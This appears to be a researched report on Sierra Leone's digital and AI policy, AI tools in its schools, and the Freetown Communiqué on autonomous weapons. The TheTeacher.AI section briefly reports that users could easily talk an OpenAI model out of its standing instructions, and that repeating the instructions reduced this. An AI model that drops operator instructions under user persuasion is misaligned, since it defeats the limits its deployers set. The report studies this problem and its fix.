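# Sierra Leone's digital agenda and the Freetown Communiqué on autonomous weapons

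## The institutions behind Sierra Leone's digital policy

Sierra Leone is a low-income country of roughly seven million people on the West African coast. Since 2018 its government has tried to modernise public administration with data and software, first through a small directorate in the president's office and later through a technology ministry as well. The government has also campaigned abroad for international law on autonomous weapons, and in April 2024 it hosted the West African conference that adopted the Freetown Communiqué, a statement supporting a binding treaty.

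An autonomous weapons system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. In diplomacy, a "legally binding instrument" is a treaty or protocol that obliges the states that join it. Representatives of the members of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS), a regional bloc, issued the communiqué. States discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under a treaty called the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). They decide by consensus, so a single objector can hold up a proposal.

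### Starting conditions

Julius Maada Bio won the presidency in 2018. Fewer than one in ten Sierra Leoneans used the internet regularly that year, according to *Inclusivity in Sierra Leone*, Mandewa-Cole's account from inside the government's digital team. Brunschwig spent July 2018 in Freetown at the new government's invitation and reported in *Innovation Diplomats* (2018) that he found one technology hub, which served about 100 people. Income per head was about $500, and the Ebola outbreak had cut the economy by a fifth in 2015. He cited a UN Development Programme estimate that outside donors financed about half of public investment programmes, and warned that donors in such a setting tend to choose the priorities.

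The United Nations scores each member state's digital government from 0 to 1. The score is the simple average of three components: online services, telecommunications infrastructure, and human capital, which mostly measures education.

| Edition | Rank | Overall score | Online services | Telecoms | Human capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 186 | 0.159 | 0.116 | 0.122 | 0.241 |
| 2018 | 174 | 0.272 | 0.347 | 0.160 | 0.308 |
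| 2020 | 174 | 0.293 | 0.306 | 0.259 | 0.314 |
| 2022 | 185 | 0.263 | 0.280 | 0.264 | 0.246 |
| 2024 | 172 | 0.304 | 0.382 | 0.259 | 0.272 |

Sierra Leone ranked 172nd out of 193 in 2024, two places higher than in 2018. Telecommunications account for essentially all of the rise in its score over those six years, because a loss in human capital cancelled out a gain in online services. Nearly all of the telecommunications gain had come by the 2020 edition. The biggest jump in the table came between 2016 and 2018, too early for the Bio government to have caused it. Only the rise in online services between 2022 and 2024 is consistent with improving digital government, and that comparison needs some caution because the UN revises its indicators between editions.

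The UN released its 2026 edition on 19 November 2026. Xinhua's *Digital government advances worldwide, but gaps persist* (2026) put the world average at 0.6675, up from 0.6382 in 2024, when Sierra Leone scored less than half the average. Xinhua did not report the country's new rank. The average for the least developed countries, which include Sierra Leone, rose by 16 percent, so a country in that group whose score has not changed since 2024 has probably fallen behind.

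Figures on phone use are harder to reconcile. Mandewa-Cole, writing around 2021, gave a mobile penetration rate of about 88 percent. Premier Media's *Sierra Leone Advances National AI Strategy to Support Digital Expansion* (2026) cited official figures suggesting that around 60 percent of the population still did not use telecommunications services. Penetration rates usually count SIM cards, and one person may hold several, which could explain much of the gap. The 2026 figure is the safer guide to how many people a digital service can reach.

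### A directorate in the president's office

Bio's first move was to create a new unit close to himself. In May 2018 Sengeh (2018), in *Transforming Government through Science, Technology, and Innovation in Sierra Leone*, announced that the president had made him chief innovation officer of the Directorate of Science, Technology and Innovation (DSTI). David Moinina Sengeh is a Sierra Leonean graduate of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The post also made him an adviser to Bio and to the chief minister of the time, David Francis. (The chief minister coordinates the work of the other ministers.)

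According to Fambul's *Directorate of Science, Technology and Innovation (DSTI)*, an entry in an online directory, DSTI sits in the Office of the President and carries out its functions through the Office of the Chief Minister. The entry also lists two advisory groups, one of government bodies and one of citizens.

DSTI's mandate was to help the government deliver its national development plan and to turn Sierra Leone into a hub for innovation and entrepreneurship. In practice, the first part meant building software and analysing data for other departments. Bio stressed the second part at the opening. *President Bio launches Sierra Leone's first directorate of science, technology and innovation*, in The Sierra Leone Telegraph, gives his stated reasons as developing human capacity and creating conditions in which local and foreign innovators could invest freely. He also promised government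 money.

Why a small team at the centre, when a ministry would have had its own budget and a seat in cabinet? The argument for it is mostly about authority. A digital team needs other ministries to hand over data and change how they work, and they have little reason to do so for a rival of equal rank. A request from the president's office is harder to ignore. A new unit can also start without inheriting an older department's staff and habits, and Brunschwig expected DSTI to become a "much-needed champion" for a field that had none. (DSTI had invited him, so his optimism deserves a small discount.)

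DSTI's position also has weaknesses. It depends on one president for its authority and may lose it under the next. Without a large budget of its own, it also had to look for partners, and it found many. The Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, a policy organisation that advises governments, supported the research for DSTI's 2019 strategy. The UBS Optimus Foundation, the Swiss bank's charitable arm, backed a schools programme that UBS's *Identifying, testing and scaling education programs in Sierra Leone* lists under DSTI's name. This support allowed a small directorate to do more than the state could have paid for, but it also exposed DSTI to the problem Brunschwig had described.

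Central authority did not fix the underlying data problem either. In October 2024, six years after DSTI's founding, Sierra Leonean officials at a forum in Pretoria still described many sector data systems as siloed. Their presentation, which the UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA) published as *Sierra Leone's Insight* (2024), listed "very minimal interoperable systems", weak technical capacity and a lack of unified standards among the country's challenges.

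Sengeh rose quickly, becoming education minister and then chief minister. Kannah (2026) still gave him that title on 4 December 2026, in *Chief Minister Hails 2026 Census, Says Government Funded 95% of Exercise*. If DSTI's original reporting line survives, its first head now runs the office through which it works. In the title of his 2018 announcement, Sengeh gave the aim as transforming government through science and technology. The strategy DSTI published in 2019 is the fullest statement of how it meant to do this. A couple of years later, Mandewa-Cole described the team as asking how to use technology to widen access to services, having already settled on using it.

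### The technology ministry and DSTI's place beside it

By the time of the Pretoria presentation, Sierra Leone also had a Ministry of Communication, Technology and Innovation, whose field is wider than DSTI's. According to *About the Ministry*, its mission includes affordable and reliable communications services, as well as policy, research and planning for technology and innovation.

Two directorates in the Ministry of Communication, Technology and Innovation now do roughly the two jobs that DSTI once combined. The ministry's *Directorate of Technology* describes a technical arm with two units. The software unit builds and maintains systems such as e-Cabinet, e-Parliament and citizen portals. The data science unit builds statistical and machine learning models for policy and maintains the infrastructure that stores government data. The ministry's *Directorate of Innovation* describes the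 other arm, which covers innovation policy, digital skills, support for startups, and links between universities and industry. The ministry calls technology "tool-driven" and innovation "outcome-driven". That distinction is clear enough on paper, although both directorates say their purpose is to improve public services.

Dated evidence suggests that DSTI remained separate from the ministry at least until the spring of 2025, although neither description mentions it. In March of that year, DSTI was working under its own name with the UN Population Fund to digitise the membership of the nursing and midwifery council (Ministry of Information and Civic Education, *DSTI & UNFPA Partner to Digitize Sierra Leone's Nursing and Midwifery Council*, 2025). On 25 April, the Ministry of Information and Civic Education (2025) published a DSTI report on its work for an armed forces loan scheme with more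 than 11,000 beneficiaries. The Digital Public Goods Alliance, an international group that promotes open-source software for public use, still names DSTI as the country's representative in its membership entry, *Sierra Leone*, but the membership dates from October 2020 and the entry may be out of date.

The president's office kept DSTI after the ministry appeared, and for at least some time both had a mandate to write software for the rest of the government. DSTI's position at the end of 2026 is less certain. The two could sensibly divide the work, with DSTI taking short projects for individual clients and the ministry running shared systems. The 2025 examples fit that division, but it is only an inference, and neither body describes its role that way.

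The Pretoria presentation describes a Digital Government Bill that would establish two agencies, one for standards and compliance and one for developing digital solutions. The second would do much of what DSTI and the Directorate of Technology do now, which may complicate the arrangement further. The ministry still called the bill "forthcoming" in August 2025.

### Strategies, laws and money

The first policy document is the National Innovation and Digital Strategy, which DSTI published in 2019 under the slogan "digitisation for all". It has three principles. "Mobile first" means designing services for phones, since few people have any other device. "Hybrid technologies" means offering the same service through several channels, including ones that work without the internet. The most ambitious principle is "country-as-AI-lab", under which Sierra Leone would study its social problems with its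 own data, develop solutions on a small scale, and extend the successful ones nationwide. Foreign researchers would get a place to build and test prototypes, and the government would get their expertise. Whether citizens benefit depends on whether trials become national services and on what rules protect the people whose data the researchers use.

Cabinet approved a broader National Digital Development Policy in December 2021, according to *Ausschreibungsmeldung Sierra Leone IKT*, a tender notice from Germany's trade promotion agency, GTAI. The officials in Pretoria presented it as the turning point that led to the specialised ministry, a national digital council and, above all, a World Bank project.

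That project, the Sierra Leone Digital Transformation Project, accounts for the largest clearly identified sum in the programme, a $50 million grant that Premier Media dates to January 2023. According to GTAI, it aims to widen broadband access, improve digital skills and increase the government's capacity to deliver services digitally. The grant comes to about $7 per inhabitant, which is useful but not enough to connect the whole country. The government also claims to have invested more than $400 million in telecommunications, but that figure is hard to assess because Premier Media gives neither a period nor a breakdown for it.

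The ministry's published lists consist mainly of plans, so they show little of what the grant has bought so far. The Directorate of Innovation's priorities for 2025 included 16 digital learning hubs, one per district, with laptops, solar power and fast internet, and training for 1,500 people in them, all with World Bank support. The only hub it reports as complete, at a school in the town of Waterloo, had support from Unicef instead. The directorate also reports training 250 startups and investing $60,000 in three competition winners. The ministry's "expected outcomes" include connecting more than 50 public bodies to a common system with a single sign-on, and linking over 20 core systems so that officials need not enter the same data twice. If the ministry achieves these, they would do more than any app to reduce the fragmentation that officials described in Pretoria.

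In Sierra Leonean policy news, "validation" means a workshop at which officials, donors and other interested groups review a near-final draft before it is approved. Headlines can announce a launch when a policy has only reached this stage. The Ministry of Communication, Technology and Innovation's *Sierra Leone's First National Data Strategy Officially Launched* (2025) describes a two-day validation workshop, which the ministry calls the final stage before the launch. The data strategy, supported by the European Union and GIZ, the German development agency, is meant to set common rules for how public bodies collect, share and protect data. The Pretoria presentation had given March 2025 as the strategy's target date. Premier Media's *S/Leone Validates First Open-Source Software Policy* (2025) reported that the ministry took an open-source software policy through the same stage in November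 2025.

Data protection law has lagged behind the government's use of data. During the Covid-19 pandemic, DSTI used anonymised phone records to study people's movements and guide district lockdowns. In October 2025 the country still had no such law, and the information minister, Chernor Bah, told officials that its absence had hurt Sierra Leone "on many levels" (Redwood-Sawyerr, 2025, *Ministry of Information Holds Pre-Legislative Session*). His ministry reported in *MoICE Concludes Final National Validation* (2025) that it had finished consulting on a draft bill on 7 November.

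On 21 April 2026 Bah announced that cabinet had approved a national data protection policy and authorised a new act. Bangura (2026) explains in *Cabinet Approves first ever Data Protection Policy* that the government will repeal the existing law on access to information and expand the commission that enforces it into a single authority. This authority will help citizens obtain public records and police how the state and companies handle personal data. One body can settle conflicts between openness and privacy more consistently than two, but officials may learn to cite privacy when refusing awkward requests, and the same regulator would decide both questions. The authority's independence will matter a great deal because the government is one of the largest holders of personal data. The policy gives citizens no enforceable rights until the bill passes. The ministry had not yet tabled it in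 parliament at the time of the announcement, and by early December 2026 there was no sign that it had passed.

Work on artificial intelligence sped up in the autumn of 2025. During the UN General Assembly the government signed a memorandum with Qhala, a Nairobi firm, to train 500 civil servants and set up 10 to 15 AI-driven workflows in government, both targets for a first phase. On 2 October it launched a national AI readiness assessment with World Bank support. *Sierra Leone Turns to AI to Modernize Public Services* (Njoya, 2025) reports both the memorandum and the assessment. In November the technology ministry signed a partnership with Nigeria's information technology agency and two other organisations on AI research, talent and the local adaptation of models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Nigeria and Sierra Leone signed Artificial Intelligence Research, Talent Development* (2025).

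The readiness assessment is the groundwork for a national AI strategy. It covers "compute" (infrastructure), "capacity" (skills) and "context" (policy and regulation). In *Sierra Leone Takes a Purpose-Driven Approach to AI*, from the Ministry of Communication, Technology and Innovation, the technology minister, Salima Monorma Bah, says that the government is asking "which national challenges AI can help us solve today". That is a sensible starting principle, but it leaves the choice of challenges open. In May 2026 the ministry held a three-day consultation with media organisations, civil society, public bodies and companies. It presented a draft readiness report and promised that the strategy, which was still to be written, would take account of local languages and culture. No public draft of the strategy appears to have followed by early December 2026, more than a year after the assessment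 began and seven years after DSTI first described the country as an AI laboratory.

### Smart Africa and the African Union

Sierra Leone has also tied its digital plans to continental ones. On 7 December 2020 the vice president, Mohamed Juldeh Jalloh, committed the country to Smart Africa, an alliance of African states that coordinates digital policy and projects. The Sierra Leone Telegraph's *Sierra Leone discusses the creation of Smart Africa with other countries* (2020) describes this as a commitment to the alliance's "creation", but Smart Africa had existed since 2013, so Jalloh's words are better read as a pledge to take part in its programme. The pledge gives officials access to shared plans and to their counterparts elsewhere, but it sets no target for Sierra Leone's connectivity or services. The telecommunications component of the country's UN score was the same in 2024 as in 2020.

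The African Union endorsed a continental AI strategy in July 2024, and governments issued the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence at a summit in Kigali in April 2025. Both are voluntary, and the technology ministry mentions neither in its statements on the national AI strategy. There is little public record of any part Sierra Leone played in shaping them.

The African Union's influence is clearest in data governance. Its development agency took part in the 2025 workshop on the national data strategy, which was drafted as part of an initiative the Union backs. According to the ministry, Sierra Leone was the second West African country, after The Gambia, to reach that stage. Sierra Leone's membership in the Union led to a document, prepared with outside money and advisers. The next step is up to the ministries that would have to share their data.

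The Ministry of Communication, Technology and Innovation has also hosted a meeting of ECOWAS ministers for telecommunications and digitalisation, according to its news listings. Bio has taken a similar position on the most capable AI systems. He demanded a greater African voice in their global governance, according to the headline of the Office of the President's *Sierra Leone's President Julius Maada Bio Calls For Stronger Global Cooperation*.

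## Data and AI in schools and public services

Most of the software that Sierra Leone's government has introduced since 2018 consists of ordinary databases that people use through a website or phone menu. A few systems use machine learning, in which software learns patterns from examples. Nearly all of these are in education, where researchers have also tested the tools most carefully.

| System | Data that goes in | Machine learning? | Main users |
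|---|---|---|---|
| Giga school maps | School locations and internet connections | Partly, to find schools in satellite images | Officials and funders |
| Exam results by phone | Exam records | No | Pupils |
| Teacher deployment tool | Teachers' preferences, school locations | No, it follows a matching rule | Teaching Service Commission |
| Education ministry chatbot | Official documents and statistics | Yes | Ministry staff |
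| TheTeacher.AI | Teachers' questions | Yes | Teachers |
| Gemini Guided Learning | Pupils' questions and answers | Yes | Pupils, in a trial |
| National Digital Identity Platform | Civil register, fingerprints | No, apart from fingerprint matching | Banks |
| Armed forces loan scheme | Contributions, loans, claims | No | Service members |
| Nursing and midwifery register | Membership records | No | The professional council |
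| Police personnel system | Staff records | No | Police managers |

### School data

Anyone building digital tools for Sierra Leone's schools has to plan for a lack of electricity. In 2020, only 34 percent of secondary schools and 6 percent of primary schools had electricity, according to figures cited in *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?* (Björkegren, Choi and colleagues, 2025). Only 8 percent of secondary schools and 1 percent of primary schools had internet access. Mobile phone signals reached 86 percent of schools, which explains why so many education projects use text messages or WhatsApp.

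Giga, a joint initiative of Unicef and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), maps schools and their connections so that governments and funders can see where to spend. Mapped schools still need electricity and someone to pay the monthly bill. The exam results service requires less from schools, because pupils send an index number from a phone and get back the matching record. According to EdTech Hub, the Teaching Service Commission, which manages the teaching workforce, began using a tool in 2024 that combines maps with teachers' preferences to fill posts.

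Education ministry staff have trouble finding the ministry's data. Mohamed Alpha, a Sierra Leonean engineer, began working with the minister's eight-person delivery team in October 2025 and described the work in an interview published by EdTech Hub, a research programme with British aid funding. Staff writing a report for donors had to ask several people for a single figure, which often came late. Alpha built a WhatsApp chatbot that searches a library of verified documents and passes the relevant passages to GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, which writes an answer and cites its source. If two documents disagree, the chatbot does not give a definite answer.

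Alpha can see from the logs that the team uses the chatbot most days, but he gives no accuracy figures. The chatbot searches documents before answering, which makes invented numbers less likely but still possible, and its answers will be out of date if the documents are. The ministry had no central data store and had not updated its website for about four years. The chatbot runs on a one-year licence, and where it will be kept in the long term is undecided. Alpha says that, in hindsight, he might have spent less time on the tool and more on the groundwork.

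### TheTeacher.AI

The best-documented AI tool in Sierra Leone is TheTeacher.AI, a WhatsApp chatbot that Fab AI, an education technology group, developed with EducAid, a charity that runs free schools in the country. When a teacher sends a question, the chatbot passes it to an OpenAI model and returns the reply. Each question goes with standing instructions to stick to education, use simple English and assume a classroom with few resources.

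Choi, Garrod and colleagues (2023), in *Are LLMs Useful in the Poorest Schools?*, describe the pilot. Without the special instructions, 40 percent of the model's sample lesson plans on climate change referred to digital whiteboards, PowerPoint or online resources. The team also found that users could easily talk the model out of its instructions. Sending them twice, before and after the conversation, raised a score for obedience from 2.4 to 9.3 out of 10. (Another language model, GPT-4, did the scoring.)

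Getting teachers to use the chatbot was harder. In April 2023, at the government's request, the team introduced it to 1,000 primary teachers at a three-day workshop. Only about 500 had WhatsApp numbers, and many arrived without data or with a flat battery. By July, 131 had used the chatbot. Across the whole pilot, 193 teachers sent 6,900 queries. Choi and colleagues estimated that 5 to 10 percent of the teachers who tried it valued it enough to use it often.

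The 2025 study covers 469 teachers and head teachers, who sent 40,350 queries over 17 months. The average was 86 each, but a few heavy users raised it. The median teacher used the chatbot about one day a month and sent three queries. Some 70 percent were active in their first month and roughly 25 percent in their seventeenth. These figures slightly overstate use, because Björkegren and colleagues left out 60 teachers who never sent a query after the day of their training. Still, having about a quarter of users still active after almost a year and a half is respectable for a free, optional tool.

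About 69 percent of conversations asked for facts or explanations of concepts, and 11 percent concerned lesson plans or assessment. Because search engines also answer factual questions, the researchers ran a random eighth of the queries through Google's Sierra Leonean site, using a Freetown internet address and a browser that imitated a common African phone, and collected the top five results. Only 2.2 percent of the results came from sites with Sierra Leone's ".sl" ending. The paper's abstract gives this as the share of local content, which goes too far because a Freetown newspaper at a ".com" address would count as American.

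#### What an answer costs

To compare costs, the researchers multiplied a web page's size by the price of mobile data. For an AI answer, they did the same and added OpenAI's charge for computing.

Mobile data cost $1.01 per gigabyte. The average search result required 2,499 kilobytes, or about 0.00238 gigabytes, so a thousand results cost $2.41. The average AI answer took only 0.80 kilobytes, and sending a thousand of them costs less than a tenth of a cent. Nearly all of the cost of AI is therefore computing, and its price fell fast:

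| Year | 1,000 AI answers | 1,000 search results |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | $30.70 | $2.41 |
| 2023 | $2.38 | $2.41 |
| 2024 | $0.30 | $2.41 |

By 2024 an AI answer cost about an eighth as much as a web page. The calculation understates the cost of searching in one respect, because it leaves out the results page and assumes the teacher opens only one result.

The formula also omits most of a chatbot project's costs. At the 2024 price, computing for all 40,350 queries would have cost about $12. Training sessions, support staff and software development, none of which the formula includes, must have cost far more. It leaves out message fees too. The pilot sent its messages through Twilio, a commercial relay service, and a fee of just over a fifth of a cent per answer would wipe out AI's advantage of $2.11 per thousand. The chatbot is still cheaper for the teacher, who pays only for data,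 as long as somebody else covers the other costs.

Reliance on a foreign vendor is also a fair objection, since OpenAI could raise its prices or withdraw a model. The developers have published the core code and the full instructions, so another group could rebuild the service, but it would still need a model to run it.

#### Quality, and what the study leaves open

Björkegren and colleagues recruited 25 teachers from around the world through an online survey platform to compare the quality of chatbot answers and web pages. Each teacher rated ten responses to queries from a pool of 100, without being told whether each came from the chatbot or a web page. On a five-point scale, the AI answers scored 1.23 points higher than the web pages for relevance and 1.12 points higher for helpfulness. Raters found inaccurate information in 10 percent of AI answers and 31 percent of search results. The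 researchers' own check found at least three errors among the 100 AI answers, including a claim that English has no two-letter words.

The gap is large, but the test favoured the chatbot. Raters saw one of the top five web results at random, while a real user would pick the most promising and perhaps check a second. The typical web text was thousands of words long and the typical AI answer was 156, so raters may have guessed which texts came from the AI. To protect confidentiality, the researchers also removed three queries that named people, places or organisations in Sierra Leone, but a general model is most likely to fail on local questions.

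The study doesn't show whether pupils learn more, because it had no comparison group of teachers without the chatbot and nobody tested the pupils. A teacher can receive a correct explanation of fractions and still teach it badly or never use it. During the school closures of 2020, live tutoring calls to Sierra Leonean primary pupils slightly increased educational activity but did not improve test scores.

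EducAid has compared four groups of 40 teachers who received different amounts of support. Its country director, Mason-Sesay, reports in *High-tech Solutions in Low-tech Contexts* that teachers with coaching used the chatbot most and for the widest range of tasks, but this again measures only use. EducAid planned to extend its wider work with AI tools to more than 1,200 schools in 2026 and to assess the effect on learning and teachers' workload. Some of its teachers copy AI-written exercises onto flattened cardboard boxes, a sensible response to the lack of printers and devices.

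### A randomised trial of AI tutoring

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial of Guided Learning, a mode of Google's Gemini chatbot that asks questions and offers hints instead of giving solutions. The trial involved 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes at 12 junior secondary schools in Port Loko District.

*Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning* (Khawar, Ogando Portela and Valdes Aspillaga, 2025) describes a trial in which researchers randomly assigned half the classes in each school and grade to use Gemini in two of their four weekly lessons. The other classes carried on as usual. The researchers registered the design before lessons began in October 2025. Many teachers taught both kinds of class, which makes it less likely that better teachers explain the result. In the Gemini lessons, pupils worked in pairs on a tablet or computer, after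 an introduction by the teacher and before a class discussion. An outside firm, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which pupils had used Gemini.

After about eight weeks, pupils in the Gemini classes scored 0.258 standard deviations higher than pupils in the other classes, after adjustment for earlier test scores. That would move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.027 to 0.488, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate. Without the adjustment, the difference was 0.216 standard deviations and not statistically significant. Adjusting was reasonable because the Gemini classes had started 0.17 standard deviations behind.

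The average conceals large differences between pupils:

- **Starting level.** The estimated gain was about 0.45 for a pupil who began one standard deviation above the average in mathematics. For one who began the same distance below it, the gain was about 0.06.
- **Grade.** The whole benefit came from grade 8, with a gain of about 0.35. In grade 7 the estimate was slightly negative, at -0.078, though it rests on only 16 classes.

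Google also gives a larger figure, 0.380, for pupils who completed the requested 12 hours, which is roughly the overall effect of 0.258 divided by the 69 percent of pupils who reached that mark. This calculation assumes that pupils who did less than 12 hours gained nothing, which is hard to believe, so 0.258 is the better number. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) converts 0.258 to between 1.2 and 1.7 years of typical learning. The conversion assumes that pupils in poorer countries normally gain only about 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations in a year, so it partly reflects how little ordinary schooling achieves there.

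It is unclear whether the government could get the same result on its own. The trial put a monitor in every school to charge devices and fix faults, and nine teachers still complained about power or internet failures. The trial also compared a whole package (devices, pair work, structured lessons and Gemini) with normal teaching, so it cannot isolate what the AI contributed. Google and Fab AI partly accept this point, calling the intervention an "integrated approach" and saying that the teachers' work was as essential as the software. The final test came straight after the lessons, so it did not measure how much pupils remembered later.

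Google helped to design, analyse and pay for this trial of its own product, and the Gates Foundation gave further support. Advance registration and outside testing reduce the risk of bias, but other researchers cannot check the analysis because the data are not public. In its final entry on the AEA RCT Registry, the American Economic Association's register of trials, the team recorded no link between dropout and treatment. But in its report, the team found that pupils in Gemini classes were about three percentage points less likely to drop out. This difference is probably too small to change the result.

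The education minister, Conrad Sackey, welcomed "strong evidence that carefully designed AI can help improve learning outcomes". "Promising" would be more accurate than "strong" for evidence from one short trial in one district. Ghahramani acknowledges that stronger pupils gained most and says Google plans trials in other countries.

### The digital identity project

The largest attempt to change a service outside schools began in September 2018, when Bio announced a partnership with two UN agencies and Kiva, an American nonprofit that arranges small loans, at the UN General Assembly. UNCDF's *Kiva, Sierra Leone and United Nations Agencies Partner* describes the aim as giving the whole population formal identity and access to financial services. The plan relied on a distributed ledger, a database that several parties share.

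A mass registration in 2017 had already enrolled more than five million people with the National Civil Registration Authority. The new platform opened in August 2019 and let a bank clerk enter a customer's national identity number, scan a fingerprint and check both against the register. ITU's *e-KYC use cases in digital financial services* describes the fingerprint matching and the digital "wallets" that stored each person's credentials.

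By January 2020 the platform had issued 3.6 million wallets, according to Kiva. Kiva created them in bulk from the existing register, so the total is a poor measure of use. People began using the wallets in February, in a pilot at one community bank. Kiva reports that the time needed to verify a customer and open an account there fell from over four hours to five minutes. In March Covid-19 forced Kiva's staff to leave the country. The agreement expired that September, and Kiva shut down the whole programme by the end of June 2022. Kiva said in its closing statement that long timelines and pandemic delays had pushed the work beyond its capacity.

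The five-minute figure suggests that the technology worked. The project failed because a national system depended on an outside organisation that could not sustain it. Kiva defends itself by saying it left open-source software for others to build on, but such software needs an owner with staff and a budget.

Privacy was another weakness. Sierra Leone had no national data protection law, so citizens had to rely on a data protection agreement between Kiva and the registration authority, to which they were not party. Kiva and the authority later amended the agreement so that data could move between the authority, the platform and DSTI for the pandemic response.

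The civil register stayed in use after the platform ended. Its director said in an online broadcast, reported by Biometric Update, that it covered more than 90 percent of the population by March 2023. The authority later agreed to share data with the technology ministry for real-time identity checks and stressed local hosting, according to RegTech Africa's *Sierra Leone's digital government drive gets push with data sharing MoU*. This gives the state more control over the system. In November 2025, however, the ministry turned to another outside partner for national systems built on blockchain, according to TechAfrica News' *Sierra Leone Partners with SIGN Foundation to Launch National Blockchain Infrastructure* (2025).

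### DSTI's service projects

DSTI's recent projects are more modest. For the armed forces loan scheme, it built a database that records registrations, monthly contributions, loans and claims. Members can check their accounts online or through USSD, a text-menu system that works on basic phones without internet access. DSTI (2025) presents this as its answer to poor connectivity in remote postings. In April 2025 the platform was "near-final" but had not yet been rolled out. DSTI promised faster approvals and less paperwork but published no baseline for judging either.

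The same gap affects its other registers, which serve useful administrative purposes that don't require AI. The nursing and midwifery register can help employers spot unqualified staff if officials keep it current. A police personnel system is meant to cover over 10,000 officers and reduce delays in promotions, transfers and pay. AYV News (2025) reports that DSTI also planned to train 1,000 of these officers in digital skills.

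Anti-corruption work has also relied on simple technology. In 2016, before DSTI existed, the Anti-Corruption Commission used British funding to start Pay No Bribe, which collected anonymous reports of petty bribery by phone and online. Officials can use the reports to identify troubled services, but the number of reports is a poor measure of corruption, because a rise may only mean that more people trust the system enough to use it.

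DSTI has also looked at machine learning for public services. It signed an agreement with Queen Mary University of London to research predicting rainfall from satellite data, but this does not appear to have led to a public service.

### The Qhala agreement

The government's broadest plan for AI in its own offices is its 30 September 2025 agreement with Qhala. The stated purpose was to "demystify AI" and help officials use it in their daily work (Wolfenden, 2025, *Government Partners with Qhala to Boost AI Adoption*). Njoya reported first-phase targets of 500 trained civil servants and 10 to 15 AI workflows, meaning routine office tasks that AI would partly take over.

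The only training on public record is a leadership course for over 50 people, including directors, senior managers, security officials and journalists. DSTI's staff taught the morning session, and Qhala's staff taught the afternoon session, which covered AI's opportunities and risks and the data governments need for it. The technology ministry (MoCTI) said the course would help decision-makers write informed policies. Even if every participant were a civil servant, 50 people would be a tenth of the target.

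By early December 2026 the ministry had not announced any working AI workflows under the agreement. In June it had set a larger training target, agreeing with the Ministry of Public Administration and Political Affairs to teach digital skills to 1,000 civil servants, according to Premier Media's *Sierra Leone to Train 1,000 Civil Servants in Digital Skills* (2026).

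## What the Freetown Communiqué says and how it was adopted

Sierra Leone's diplomats organised the conference that produced the Freetown Communiqué, and the offices that run the country's digital programmes had no visible part in it. The country's mission to the UN in Geneva proposed the meeting, and the Ministry of Foreign Affairs and International Cooperation hosted it with the Centre for Accountability and Rule of Law (CARL), a civil society group in Freetown. In *Keynote Address*, President Bio (2024) thanked all three when he opened the conference on 17 April 2024, and mentioned DSTI only as evidence that his government welcomes new technology. Published accounts of the two-day conference mention no role for DSTI or Sengeh.

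### Preparations and attendance

The Sierra Leonean government announced the conference in early March, a few months after the UN General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons. According to Owl Press' *Sierra Leone to Host ECOWAS Conference on Autonomous Weapons* (2024), the government wanted to encourage ECOWAS members to "prioritize substantive human control" and to build momentum towards a common position on an international agreement.

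On 4 April, two weeks before the conference, Sierra Leone's mission in Geneva briefed the ambassadors of ECOWAS states there. Lansana Gberie, Sierra Leone's ambassador and the conference's chief organiser, told them that autonomous weapons would be easy to copy and pass on. Costa Rica's ambassador, Christian Guillermet Fernandez, described his country's earlier work on the subject. The Calabash Newspaper's *Freetown to Host Inaugural ECOWAS Summit on Autonomous Weapons Security* (2024) reported that the organisers already expected the conference to end with a consensus document. Two weeks is a short time for governments to study a draft, and there is no public record of when one circulated or who wrote it.

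The foreign minister, Musa Timothy Kabba, briefed the press on the eve of the conference. *S/L Hosts ECOWAS Conference on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Fullah, 2024) reports that the organisers had secured funding but does not name the funder.

Attendance at the conference is hard to establish. AYV News' *Sierra Leone to host ECOWAS Conference on Peace, Security* (2024) predicted more than 100 delegates, including foreign ministers. The foreign ministry's report, published as This Day SL's *Sierra Leone hosts first regional conference on autonomous weapons* (2024), says Kabba welcomed "other ECOWAS Foreign Ministers" but names none of them. Conteh's *ECOWAS Adopts Communiqué on Use of Autonomous Weapons in Sub-Region* (2024) names one, Mamadou Tangara of The Gambia. The communiqué lists no participating states, so the public evidence confirms ministers from only two countries, Sierra Leone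 and The Gambia.

ECOWAS sent Abdel-Fatau Musah, its commissioner for political affairs, peace and security, to the conference, and the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, spoke by video. Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons law, joined an expert panel. According to Article 36's *Sierra Leone Regional Conference*, he spoke about the combination of prohibitions and regulations that a treaty should contain. The communiqué uses the same combination, although it was already common in treaty proposals.

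It is unknown whether Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger took part. Their military governments announced in January 2024 that they were leaving ECOWAS immediately, but the bloc's treaty requires a year's notice. Their withdrawal became formal only on 29 January 2025, according to sources including UNOWAS, the UN office for the region. They were therefore still formally members in April 2024, and a statement by "representatives of ECOWAS Member States" could have included them. No account of the conference records them as attending. Five months later, an ECOWAS meeting on the laws of war in Abuja had speaking slots for the other twelve members but not for these three. They may have been absent from Freetown too, but the Abuja meeting is not enough to establish that.

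### The case made at the opening

Bio objected mainly to machines making life-and-death decisions in war, which he linked to doubts about who would answer for unlawful attacks and how civilians would be protected. He also warned that a race between states to build more advanced systems could escalate conflicts. He argued that the legal and ethical standards countries have developed over centuries for judging conduct in war should keep pace with AI.

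The part of the speech most specific to West Africa concerned armed groups. Bio, the president of a country that had been through a civil war, called the "ease of replication and transfer" of autonomous weapons alarming, because insurgents, terrorists and criminals could use them against fragile states. This is a good reason for West African governments to care about a technology that few of them will develop, but a treaty would only partly address the threat. A treaty binds states, so it can oblige them to control exports and guard their stockpiles, which would keep some military systems away from armed groups. It would do much less about groups that assemble weapons from commercial drones and freely available software, and this problem will grow as the weapons become easier to copy.

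Bio also argued that African states should shape global norms and "not be mere recipients, targets or beneficiaries of them". Nakamitsu supported him on this point, telling delegates that the issue concerns every country, not only heavily armed ones. According to allAfrica, Musah said that weapons similar to autonomous ones were already carrying out air attacks without human control, though the published reports of his speech give no example.

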